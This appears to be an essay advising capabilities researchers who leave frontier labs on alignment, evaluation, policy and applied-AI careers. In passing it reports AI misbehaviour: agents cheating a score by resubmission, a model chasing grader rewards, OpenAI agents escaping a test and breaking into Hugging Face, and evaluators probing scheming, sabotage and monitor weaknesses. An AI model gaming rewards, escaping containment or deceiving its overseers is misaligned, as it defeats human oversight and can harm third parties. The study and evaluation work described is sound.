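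In the comments on *Request*, one side thought alignment and capabilities research were hard to separate in areas well beyond interpretability and its debugging tools. For example, understanding how brains produce empathy might help people build AI that is kinder, but also AI that is more capable. On this view, researchers who insist on work with no value for capabilities will end up with projects too narrow to matter in time.

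The skeptic who wanted to measure safety and general ability separately conceded that the two overlap when people reason about them in the abstract, but thought that experiments could still tell them apart and that trusting researchers' own calculations had encouraged them to take risks. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has adopted a similar rule. On its *Research Projects* page, it rules out research that makes models safer only by making them more capable in general.

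RLHF would probably have passed the skeptic's test, because it didn't improve general ability by the usual measures. In 2022 OpenAI researchers reported that this training slightly lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard language tests. Yet people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The training had made something people wanted to use, and the success of ChatGPT brought in much of the money that paid for later models. The skeptic is right that measurement is better than intuition, but benchmarks don't measure how a method will affect investment.

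Chen and colleagues also measured safety and general ability separately, but they did so to reject methods that made a model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They would have accepted a method that made it better at all three, whereas the skeptic wanted to screen out methods that improve general ability. Anyone could also replace the safety benchmarks in their published software with capabilities benchmarks and have agents work on those instead.

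Researchers can reduce spillover by keeping results private, but then other alignment researchers can't use them. In 2018 Soares's institute decided to keep most of its new research private, and one person involved later thought it should have shared more. As a compromise, a commenter on the 2023 post proposed that when anyone building AGI will need to discover an idea anyway, the researcher keep it private until someone else publishes it, then continue openly. People who have worked at a frontier lab are well placed to do this, since they know which ideas the labs don't have yet.

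### Research that AI agents already do

In their main study, Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each problem. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

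Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compared the agents with 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and up to eight hours each to devise a method. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%.

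The comparison favors the agents because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. Researchers at frontier labs might have done better than the people in the study, too. But when Chen and colleagues gave new agents the human ideas as starting points, these agents did no better than agents that chose their own direction. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

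In an earlier Anthropic project, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The company's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the agents recovered 97% of the performance otherwise lost to weak supervision, in 800 hours of combined work and for about $18,000.

Both projects had a score to improve. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI can judge research without one. Experienced safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements with a partner, and then rescored the proposals. The test used 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had been confident and the scores were far apart. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal the researchers preferred 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Most models did little better than guessing.

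The 77% makes the human judges look better than they were. Before the discussions and filtering, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. One critic calculated that the judges spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the models had little time to think and couldn't search the web.

Fable 5 also did much worse when both proposals in a pair answered the same question. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. Models seem to have overweighted how directly each proposal answered the shared question. A better prompt might fix that, and Baig and colleagues expect future models to do as well as people.

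AI judgment looks much better when experiments can correct it. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight AI research tasks and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score using less than half as much compute.

### What is left for a newcomer

Someone arriving from capabilities work is good at training models and running experiments to raise a score, which agents can now do for $4 an hour. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, let agents search for methods, and refine the best ones. A newcomer should therefore expect to spend less time inventing training methods and more time working out how to detect failures that nobody has measured yet.

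Checking the agents is also difficult. Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. Researchers at Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit that runs AI safety projects, found that each of their automated runs produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled output. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that people who read this output often got the wrong impression.

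*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that AI agents could convince researchers that a dangerous AI is safe without trying to deceive anyone. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among a hundred of them may be little better evidence than one agent's conclusion. Irving co-wrote the paper, but Resolution is still investing heavily in automation. His colleagues expect much of the work to be mundane, such as writing software tests and getting one company's model to check another's. An engineer who has built training systems could help with this almost immediately, though learning to judge research would take longer.

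If a researcher who switches to alignment needs two years to develop good judgment, models may have it by then too. But Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that if AI advances quickly, people are too slow and scarce to do all the necessary work themselves, so somebody has to make the automation trustworthy soon. Staying in capabilities work would not protect a researcher from being overtaken either, since agents are also improving at that.

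### Does alignment research suit impatient people?

The 2022 commenter doubted that alignment would appeal to impatient researchers, some of whom may just dislike slow work. Alignment research now suits people who want quick feedback, because an agent can try a new method in half an hour. In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, Shah said his team usually plans for problems three months to five years away. Resolution's theoretical projects would suit impatient researchers less well, since its founders admit that all the projects could fail. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious failures may appear only when AI systems work for days at a time, which would make experiments much slower.

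The usual reply to people who want the benefits of AI soon is that unsolved alignment is holding those benefits back. This reply has some merit. Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes a new OpenAI model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. The model also pursues whatever an automated grader would reward, and most of the user feedback Zvi saw was negative. Fixing these problems would benefit a scientist who wants help curing a disease.

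But OpenAI released the model anyway, and said it would prioritize making later ones nicer to work with. Irpan observed that companies are good at solving the alignment problems that stand in the way of profit and willing to ignore the rest. The reply therefore works best for problems that companies would fix without being asked, and fixing them is close to capabilities work, as RLHF was. The problem of controlling superintelligence holds back the benefits only if someone refuses to build or launch superintelligence until researchers solve it.

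If nobody refuses, though, one person's switch to alignment will hardly delay advanced AI. In the earlier calculation, the switch lowers the chance of catastrophe with almost no extra waiting, so even the most impatient person should want it. The 2022 doubt is a much better objection to making the whole industry solve alignment first than to one person changing jobs.

It still applies to researchers who want to build the next model themselves, because no alignment job will let them do that. Irpan was instead interested in how to make agents choose good actions, and the safety team was a good place to work on that. He put the chance of AI catastrophe at only about 2%, which he thought was worth taking seriously, but he didn't calculate how much good he would do by moving.

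## Moving to independent evaluation, government or public advocacy

Researchers who leave a frontier lab can also try to influence the labs from outside by testing models at an independent evaluator, taking a technical job in government, or working on policy and public opinion. Evaluators have gained much better access to the labs since September 2026, so working at one offers more than it did a year ago. But these jobs involve little building, and most people known to have taken them came from safety or policy teams.

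### Testing models at an evaluator

An evaluator tries to establish what a model can do and whether its developer could control it. Staff invent tasks, write the software that lets a model attempt them, and read long transcripts to work out whether the model failed, cheated or held back on purpose. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4. These groups tested GPT-5 to see how well it could work alone for long periods, deceive its supervisors, plan laboratory experiments and attack computer systems. Some evaluators specialize, such as Apollo Research, whose *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage.

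Other parts of the job involve auditing AI companies and trying to break their safeguards. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, its staff read internal documents, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, later did the same at OpenAI. METR's president also testified to the US Senate about incidents involving AI agents.

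METR has money to hire, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. At the middle of its advertised salary range, that would pay for about 180 years of researchers' work, though METR also has to pay for computing power and other staff. Until recently, the labs' reluctance to share information probably limited evaluators more than a shortage of people did. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies shared their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, but each company decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

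### How evaluators got inside the labs

Over the summer of 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Dario Amodei proposed bringing outside evaluators into the labs, and Sam Altman promised these evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

Anthropic announced its version on October 15. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with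 alignment colleagues.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors inside the largest banks. But unlike a bank, which can't pick its regulator, Anthropic picked METR. Experts told Reuters they were worried about OpenAI picking its own evaluators too.

OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on November 16, and their tasks are much narrower. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability firm, is analyzing models during training, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the main audience for this work is OpenAI's researchers.

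Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluation groups seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts it and isn't on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements but pointed out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

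OpenAI had recently fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that the three had shared information improperly during an outside collaboration. Even if the company was right, other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators.

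### What evaluators can publish

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing what it removed. Evaluators with less access have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier whose evaluators will receive more information and won't need approval.

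OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

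A researcher who wants to warn the public therefore faces a trade-off. An evaluator will keep learning about new models but may have to publish an alarming conclusion without the evidence for it. An independent writer can publish opinions without a lab's permission, but knows little about what has happened at the lab since leaving and still has to keep the old employer's secrets.

### Technical posts in government

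Government testers do much of the same work. In November 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes published their first joint evaluation, of an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their staff measured the model's skills in biology, hacking and software, and tried to get around its safeguards. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90% of the cyber tasks for non-experts but only 36% of those at apprentice level. The testers also got it to give answers it should have refused.

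A government scientist can brief the officials who write the rules, and may know things about foreign weapons programs that no nonprofit knows. Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance work, is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, according to 80,000 Hours. Her career shows that someone from a lab can reach a senior technical post in government, although her background was in policy rather than training models.

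The influence depends on who is in power, and an American who joins the government to slow AI down may end up working for people who want to speed it up. The American institute's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were voluntary, and in 2025 the Trump administration dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name. Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026) reports that Trump has since called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and said that any slowdown would only benefit China.

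### Policy, writing and campaigning

People in this group write forecasts, draft proposed rules, brief officials and talk to journalists. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI companies could lose control of their systems. Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that he had read it. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI, an institute that advocates independent audits of AI companies' procedures, tests and safeguards.

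Many of the demands on AI companies are still so vague that they need a technical person to define them. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, wants companies to disclose their progress toward self-improving AI, report accidents and near misses, and prove they meet minimum standards (Rai 2026, *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*). OpenAI called for mandatory incident reporting and independent safety assessments that same week. Few legislators have ever seen a training run, but a law along these lines would have to define what counts as a near miss in one.

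Researchers who leave to campaign can't count on an audience. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI a year later. Fortune (2026) judged that neither exit had the effect of Jacob Coxon's, although hardly anyone had heard of Coxon. Coxon resigned during a series of AI incidents, and the next researcher to leave may do so at a quieter time.

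### What a capabilities researcher adds

METR's work at OpenAI involves sampling checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and records of what the model did. Someone who has run this kind of training knows how models learn to exploit their graders and which records would show it. They are also more likely to notice when a company has handed over the wrong records.

Capabilities researchers who move to independent evaluation can also judge claims about the automation of AI research. METR reviewed the claims about this in Anthropic's risk reports in May and November 2026. Benton told Reuters that nobody can oversee AI systems at the scale on which the labs train them. A pretraining researcher would know from experience how much of the work people still do and which parts they no longer check.

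Former employees also know how a lab runs, such as who can delay a release and which written policies people ignore when a deadline is close. Von Arx said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. A former employee on the evaluator's staff could provide some of that help without being on OpenAI's list of approved contacts.

The advantage of having worked at a lab has limits. Someone who worked on model architecture can't apply that expertise directly at Anthropic, where architecture is off limits even to METR. Knowledge of training methods also goes out of date within months, though embedded access would slow this. And a person who still owns shares in a lab may have to stay out of assessments of that lab, where their knowledge would be most useful.

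### Where people went

The table covers eight people who left frontier labs. Benton's reason comes from his public post, and Kokotajlo's from a statement quoted by the New York Post (2024). Mrinank Sharma did not say exactly why he resigned, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), but his letter gives some indication. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reports what he did next.

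| Person | Former work | Left | Stated reason | Next occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | Governance lead, OpenAI | 2023 | None widely reported | UK AI Security Institute |
| Geoffrey Irving | Language models and alignment, Google DeepMind | By mid-2024 | None widely reported | UK AI Security Institute, then Resolution |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Forecasting and governance, OpenAI | April 2024 | Lost hope that OpenAI would act responsibly | Founded the AI Futures Project |
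| Miles Brundage | Policy research, OpenAI | October 2024 | Wanted independence and more freedom to publish | Founded AVERI |
| Rosie Campbell | Policy research, OpenAI | November 2024 | Unsettled by changes at the company and the loss of colleagues | Eleos AI, which studies the possible welfare of AI systems |
| Mrinank Sharma | Head of safeguards research, Anthropic | February 2026 | Had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions | Writing and studying poetry |
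| Joe Benton | Safety research, Anthropic | August 2026 | Wanted to inform the public from outside | METR |
| David Robinson | Safety reports, OpenAI | 2026 | Thought OpenAI was not careful enough | Wrote an essay for *The Atlantic*; next job not reported |

Six of the eight went on to other organizations that work on AI, though two of them, Kokotajlo and Brundage, had to found theirs. Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2027* a year after he left OpenAI, and Brundage launched AVERI about 15 months after leaving. Both were already well known in AI policy. An engineer with no public reputation would find it harder to raise money and would probably need an employer.

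The record is also a poor guide for capabilities researchers. Irving is the only person in the table who had led capabilities work, and he also did alignment research. Fortune (2025) described an "exodus" of safety researchers from OpenAI. A safety researcher who joins METR, or a policy researcher who founds an institute, continues much the same work, but a pretraining specialist who did either would be changing occupation.

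The two best-known people to leave after working on capabilities did not take jobs like these. Hinton was 75 when he left Google and didn't need a new career. Coxon asked friends and people in AI safety for advice only after deciding to leave the industry, according to the Hindustan Times.

The record doesn't include people who leave quietly, which may be a common way to stop. A researcher who takes a job at a hospital software company or goes home to raise children has no reason to publish a letter. The record also leaves out people who applied to an evaluator and didn't get in, and those who spent a year campaigning and regretted it.

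### What people had planned when they quit

In October 2026 *New York Magazine* published interviews with eight people who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The Chinese blog 不懂经 summarized them in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026). The eight left in different years, some because they feared that AI would escape human control, some because they objected to military work, and some because they thought they could study unemployment and social change better from outside a company.

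Coxon knew that he didn't want to take part, that he would resign and that he would probably tell people why, but he had no idea what he would do after that. He made up his mind after discussing Anthropic's plans for the next year with its head of research. Some people in those discussions no longer expected governments to regulate AI in time.

Some researchers tried other options before leaving the frontier labs. Kokotajlo pushed for change inside OpenAI, but found that its leaders listened carefully, said they agreed and did nothing. Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, including time on its Superalignment team, then moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left that company too. Moving to a lab with a better reputation for safety, as Wu first did, is probably the easiest option for anyone who has lost faith in an employer but still likes the work.

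Brundage had the clearest purpose: he didn't want AI companies to evaluate their own work, and he went on to build an organization that could help others evaluate it. Pamela Mishkin, who had led OpenAI's economic research team, expected the transition to advanced AI to be painful and wanted to make it gentler. Both already worked on questions they could pursue without a lab's computers.

Everyone interviewed had left, so the interviews can't show how many colleagues stayed because they had no plan. They give some idea of what frightens people about leaving. Kokotajlo recalled a researcher telling him that he was nobody now and asking who would protect him. Coxon said staying at a lab was one way to cope with feeling powerless, because people who watch the next model being trained at least feel involved.

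An embedded evaluator keeps some of that involvement. The six METR staff at Anthropic can still watch a frontier lab at work, and they have an institution to support them if they publish something unwelcome. For someone with Coxon's fears and no plan, an embedded role may be more attractive than a grant to work alone.

### Who these jobs suit

Evaluation suits people who want influence and can tolerate being ignored. The terms Anthropic and OpenAI have announced let evaluators publish findings but not stop a training run, so a warning works only if the company, the government or the public acts on it. People may also assume that evaluators would have spotted anything serious, even though OpenAI has asked them to look at only a few things. An evaluator who finds little in one training run could make the whole company look safer than it is.

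People who stay at a lab because they fear its rivals should find evaluation more interesting than most alternatives. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and these researchers could learn from its published reports whether a competitor is as reckless as they believe. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have also signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, so outsiders may eventually compare more companies. Confidentiality rules will prevent evaluators from telling one lab everything they know about another, but partial reports would still be better than rumors.

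Researchers who are impatient for AI's benefits, such as new medicines, have less reason to object to evaluation than to a pause. Companies present outside evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing down, so these researchers could accept a job in evaluation. For the same reason, someone who believes the labs must slow down may prefer campaigning.

Public advocacy suits people who have something to say and don't mind being attacked for it. Some supporters of fast AI development treated Coxon's resignation as part of a plot to bring in rules that favor the biggest companies. An engineer who dislikes politics would probably be unhappy in this work and not very good at it.

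None of these jobs offers much to a researcher who most enjoys building a new system and seeing it work for the first time. Evaluators write plenty of software, and breaking into a monitoring system is a good puzzle, but the end product is a report about someone else's model. The researcher would spend the day reading logs from systems that former colleagues trained.

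## Building AI away from the frontier

A researcher can stop capabilities work and still build AI for a living. One person told the job seeker under *Request* to "work on applications of existing AI, not the frontier." This person thought making products with the best models isn't the dangerous part, but ruled out support jobs at companies that advance capabilities.

Building AI away from the frontier is probably the most attractive offer for researchers who like to build and want to see AI help people soon. But it is easy to get wrong, because many of the new companies that recruit them are trying to build superintelligence.

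### How long a new drug takes

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs, and about half of patients die within three to five years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the scarring but don't reverse it. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to discover drugs, is testing a new drug, rentosertib. One of its AI programs identified a protein to target and another designed a molecule to block it, according to the company's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). The lead investigator of the current trial says nobody had linked that protein to fibrosis before.

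Insilico started the search in 2019, had its molecule by early 2021, and has spent most of the time since then testing it. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* describes an earlier trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, those who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so chance may explain part of the difference.

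The Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval, gave its first dose in September 2026. It will compare the drug with a placebo over 52 weeks in 320 patients in China. The lead investigator said in an announcement by Insilico Medicine (2026) that approval should come three to four years after the start of the trial if things go well. That means 2029 or 2030, at least ten years after the search for the drug began. AI shortened the search, which took only about a year and a half of that time. Many people who have the disease now will not live to see the drug approved.

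Insilico found another drug, garutadustat, within 12 months, after making and testing only about 115 compounds, but four more years passed before the first patient took it in a Phase 2 trial (Insilico Medicine, 2026). If a researcher left a frontier lab today and designed a drug within a year, and the drug then moved at rentosertib's speed, doctors could prescribe it in about 2036.

The design work uses generative models, which many capabilities researchers know well, but the researchers would need chemists and biologists to tell them whether a result made sense. The jobs don't rely on charity; Insilico brought in about $106 million in the first half of 2026 and made a profit.

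### Faster results in materials

New materials, unlike drugs, don't have to go through clinical trials. CuspAI, a British startup, helped the Finnish chemicals company Kemira search 300 trillion possible molecular structures. Within six months Kemira had 20 new validated candidates, according to Verdict's *CuspAI launches AI Materials Foundry, raises $450m Series B*. That is much faster than drug development, though a validated candidate is still not a product.

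Radical AI in New York has a laboratory that makes and measures more than 25 alloys a day. Its software reads papers, proposes an experiment, sends it to the machines and uses the result to plan the next one. This work needs people who can train models on scarce, noisy data and people who can keep robots running.

Claims about the whole field deserve more suspicion than these individual results. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) repeats an estimate that researchers with AI discover 44% more materials. The same figure appeared in a 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student, and MIT said in 2025 that it had no confidence in that paper's data.

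### Products built on existing models

Products can help people within months. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, used an OpenAI model to build a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. In a 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits, Penda and OpenAI found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they felt better afterwards, so the benefit to their health is less certain than the drop in errors.

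Most products are less moving than this. Fin, formerly Intercom, sells an AI agent that answers customers' questions, and Salesforce agreed to buy the company for $3.6 billion. In *Golden age of applications*, Tunguz treats the sale as evidence of a boom, but he invests in software companies and has reason to hope for one.

The main skill in both cases is making an unreliable model useful by testing it on real requests, deciding what it may do alone, and noticing when it fails. A capabilities researcher would be good at the testing. Someone who enjoys inventing training methods might be bored by the rest.

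### Security and tools for testing models

Security offers hard puzzles with clear answers. In 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws by themselves. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and 18 real ones they hadn't known about. Trail of Bits, a security company, came second with a system that used existing commercial language models.

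Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Amazon's engineers used it on Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. They reported in 2024 that writing the proofs had exposed four bugs and automated testing had found 21 more. Capabilities researchers who have trained models to prove theorems already know some of the software used in this work. But Amazon also trains general models, so the strict reply under *Request* would exclude even this job.

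The same problem affects work to protect AI models from theft. 80,000 Hours' *Ask a career advisor* lists director of security engineering at Google DeepMind as an example of useful work. The reply forbids jobs that support a frontier lab, but this one could also stop a less careful group from stealing a dangerous model. A blanket rule against support jobs is simple to follow but may be wrong in this case.

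Other engineers build tools for interpreting and testing models. In 2024 the AI Security Institute released Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which METR and others have adopted. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, built Neuronpedia, a website where researchers can look up what different parts of a language model respond to. Neither project requires training a large model, and both need people who can write reliable software for outside users. These tools may also help capabilities engineers, as alignment research sometimes does.

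### Neolabs

Many researchers who leave frontier labs choose none of these jobs and instead join or found a *neolab*, a new, heavily funded AI research company. The Economist counted 29 neolabs that had started within two years and raised $23 billion between them, according to *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026). Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product.

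Neolabs give researchers hard problems, a small team, plenty of computing power and shares that may become very valuable. Investors often don't ask for a product. According to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*, Stanford doctoral student Ben Spector had no product idea when he sought funding for his lab, Flapping Airplanes, which raised $180 million.

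The table compares four neolabs. Its sources are Safe Superintelligence's website, Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (2026), The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, and Observer's *Jeff Bezos-Backed Startup Receives $300M Seed Round to Build an A.I. Scientist* (2025).

| Neolab | Best-known founder | Stated aim | Reported funding |
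|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI | A safe superintelligence, and no other product | $8 billion in total |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind | Superintelligence through reinforcement learning | $1.1 billion in its first round |
| Recursive Superintelligence | Richard Socher, formerly of Salesforce | Superintelligence through AI that improves itself | $650 million at launch |
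| Periodic Labs | Liam Fedus, formerly of OpenAI | An AI scientist for physics and materials | $300 million at launch |

Three of the four want to build superintelligence, so a researcher who moves to one of them from OpenAI would still be doing capabilities work. Safe Superintelligence is the most tempting for a worried researcher because it promises to keep safety ahead of capabilities, but it also plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible". It has nothing to sell in the meantime, so it may face less commercial pressure than OpenAI or Anthropic. But if a rival gets close to superintelligence first, Safe Superintelligence's staff will have to choose between keeping the safety promise and keeping up, a choice Anthropic's researchers already complain about.

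Discovery Loop belongs with these three. Since its launch in August, it has raised $1.2 billion and its AI agents have run more than 5,000 cycles of improving its own models and infrastructure, according to UA.News' *Jeff Dean’s AI startup raises $1.2 billion*. It will work on machine learning first, then on medicine, materials and energy. Inc. Russia lists Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to warn about AI, among the investors. A researcher with doubts could easily take his investment as reassurance, though it doesn't make the work safe.

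Periodic Labs said at its launch that it had no plans to pursue AGI. Its system proposes a material, directs robots to make and test it, and learns from the measured result, including failures that nobody would normally publish. Rishabh Agarwal, who had worked on reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, left Meta after five months to help start it. According to Financial Express' *IITian rejects Meta’s million-dollar job offer to launch an Nvidia-backed startup*, he gave up a package worth about $10 million, rather than the $1 million that most accounts mention. His choice shows that at least one sought-after researcher was willing to give up millions to work on scientific AI instead of at a frontier lab, though he also got a founder's role in a company that might make him richer.

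A researcher who joins a neolab to get away from the race could easily be recruited back to a frontier lab by a former boss. In January 2026 Luke Metz and Barret Zoph left Thinking Machines Lab for OpenAI, less than a year after the neolab was founded. Andrew Tulloch, another co-founder, had already gone back to Meta, and Verdict reports that Daniel Gross also left Safe Superintelligence for Meta.

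### A test for non-frontier work

A company's name or mission statement is a poor guide to what its staff do. Four questions about the particular job are more useful:

- Is the model general, or can it do only one kind of task?
- Does the method carry over to training frontier models?
- Do the people doing the work publish their results?
- Does revenue from the work flow to a frontier lab?

The table applies them to the rentosertib project and to Recursive's automated AI research.

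| Question | Rentosertib | Recursive's AI research |
|---|---|---|
| General model? | No, the programs choose drug targets and design molecules | The aim is superintelligence |
| Method carries over? | Mostly not | Yes, it makes training faster and uses chips better |
| Published? | Yes, in scientific journals | Partly, including some code |
| Revenue to a frontier lab? | Little, if any, is visible | Unknown |

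Recursive's case depends mainly on whether its method carries over to frontier models. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea for improving AI training, tests it and uses the result to choose the next experiment. The system trained a small language model to a set quality about 1.3 times as fast as the best public effort. It also made better use of graphics chips, closing 18% of the gap between the previous best result and the estimated ideal. The training tests used small models, so some of the gains may disappear at frontier scale. But every frontier lab wants faster training, and anyone can study the code Recursive released.

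Publication therefore counts in favor of Insilico's project and against Recursive's. Other scientists can check Insilico's published account of how it found a drug target, or look for drugs of their own, but if Recursive publishes a better way to train language models, its competitors can use it. Keeping the method secret helps only for a while, because researchers who return to a frontier lab take what they have learned with them, even if their contracts forbid it.

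Researchers who build a narrow model may still speed up capabilities work. Ricursive Intelligence, a separate company with a similar name, builds AI that designs computer chips. *Ricursive Intelligence*, a page by its investor Sequoia Capital, says the chips will speed up "our path to artificial superintelligence". The company's model can do only one kind of task, but that task helps train general models. Flapping Airplanes could speed up the race without building the largest model, because frontier labs would benefit from its plan to train models with less data and computing power. Flapping Airplanes has since raised another $1 billion, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*.

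Periodic Labs falls in between. A job making its robots better at mixing powders clearly passes, but one improving the reinforcement learning behind its agents may not, since the same method could train agents for other work. The company also helps chipmakers remove heat from chips, which could make the chips that train frontier models more powerful. An applicant should ask which of these jobs they would have and whether they could refuse to be moved to another.

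The test covers only whether work speeds up general AI, but specialized AI can be dangerous in other ways. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small drug company reported that they had set their molecule-designing model to favor toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Someone moving into biology or chemistry should also ask who can use the company's model and how the company vets its users.

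### Whether applications fund the race

People who build products on existing models usually pay a frontier lab for access, and the lab can spend the money on its next model. The forum post *AI capabilities vs AI products* raised this problem in March 2023, using the example of an app that counts calories from photos of meals. Its makers would also compete with other app makers, and all of them would then want better models from the labs.

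The post's main reply was that models would become a cheap commodity, so the labs would earn little from app makers. This was partly right. Companies can now download good models and run them without paying the lab that made them, but many still pay for the best ones.

A better reply is that a capabilities researcher who moves to a small app company probably takes much more from the lab than their share of the company's fees gives back, as long as the lab can't easily replace them. Suppose a lab has half of its customers' payments left after covering the cost of running the model. An app company would then have to spend about $3.9 million a year on models to cover the $1.94 million that OpenAI pays the researcher in the earlier example. If 20 people worked at the company, each would be responsible for only a twentieth of that spending. This could be different at a company that spends hundreds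 of millions of dollars on one lab's models.

A new app may also push other founders out of the market, and some of them may take jobs in capabilities research. The reply in 2023 was that this would take years. Nearly four years have passed, so that reply is weaker now, though nobody seems to have measured the effect.

Keeping money away from the labs entirely would be difficult. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes companies that compete for customers while investing in one another and using the same cloud providers. Even a materials startup may rent computers from Google. Almost no technology company could truthfully say that its work brings no money to a frontier lab, so a sensible applicant would ask how much it brings.

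### Whether general AI would cure diseases sooner

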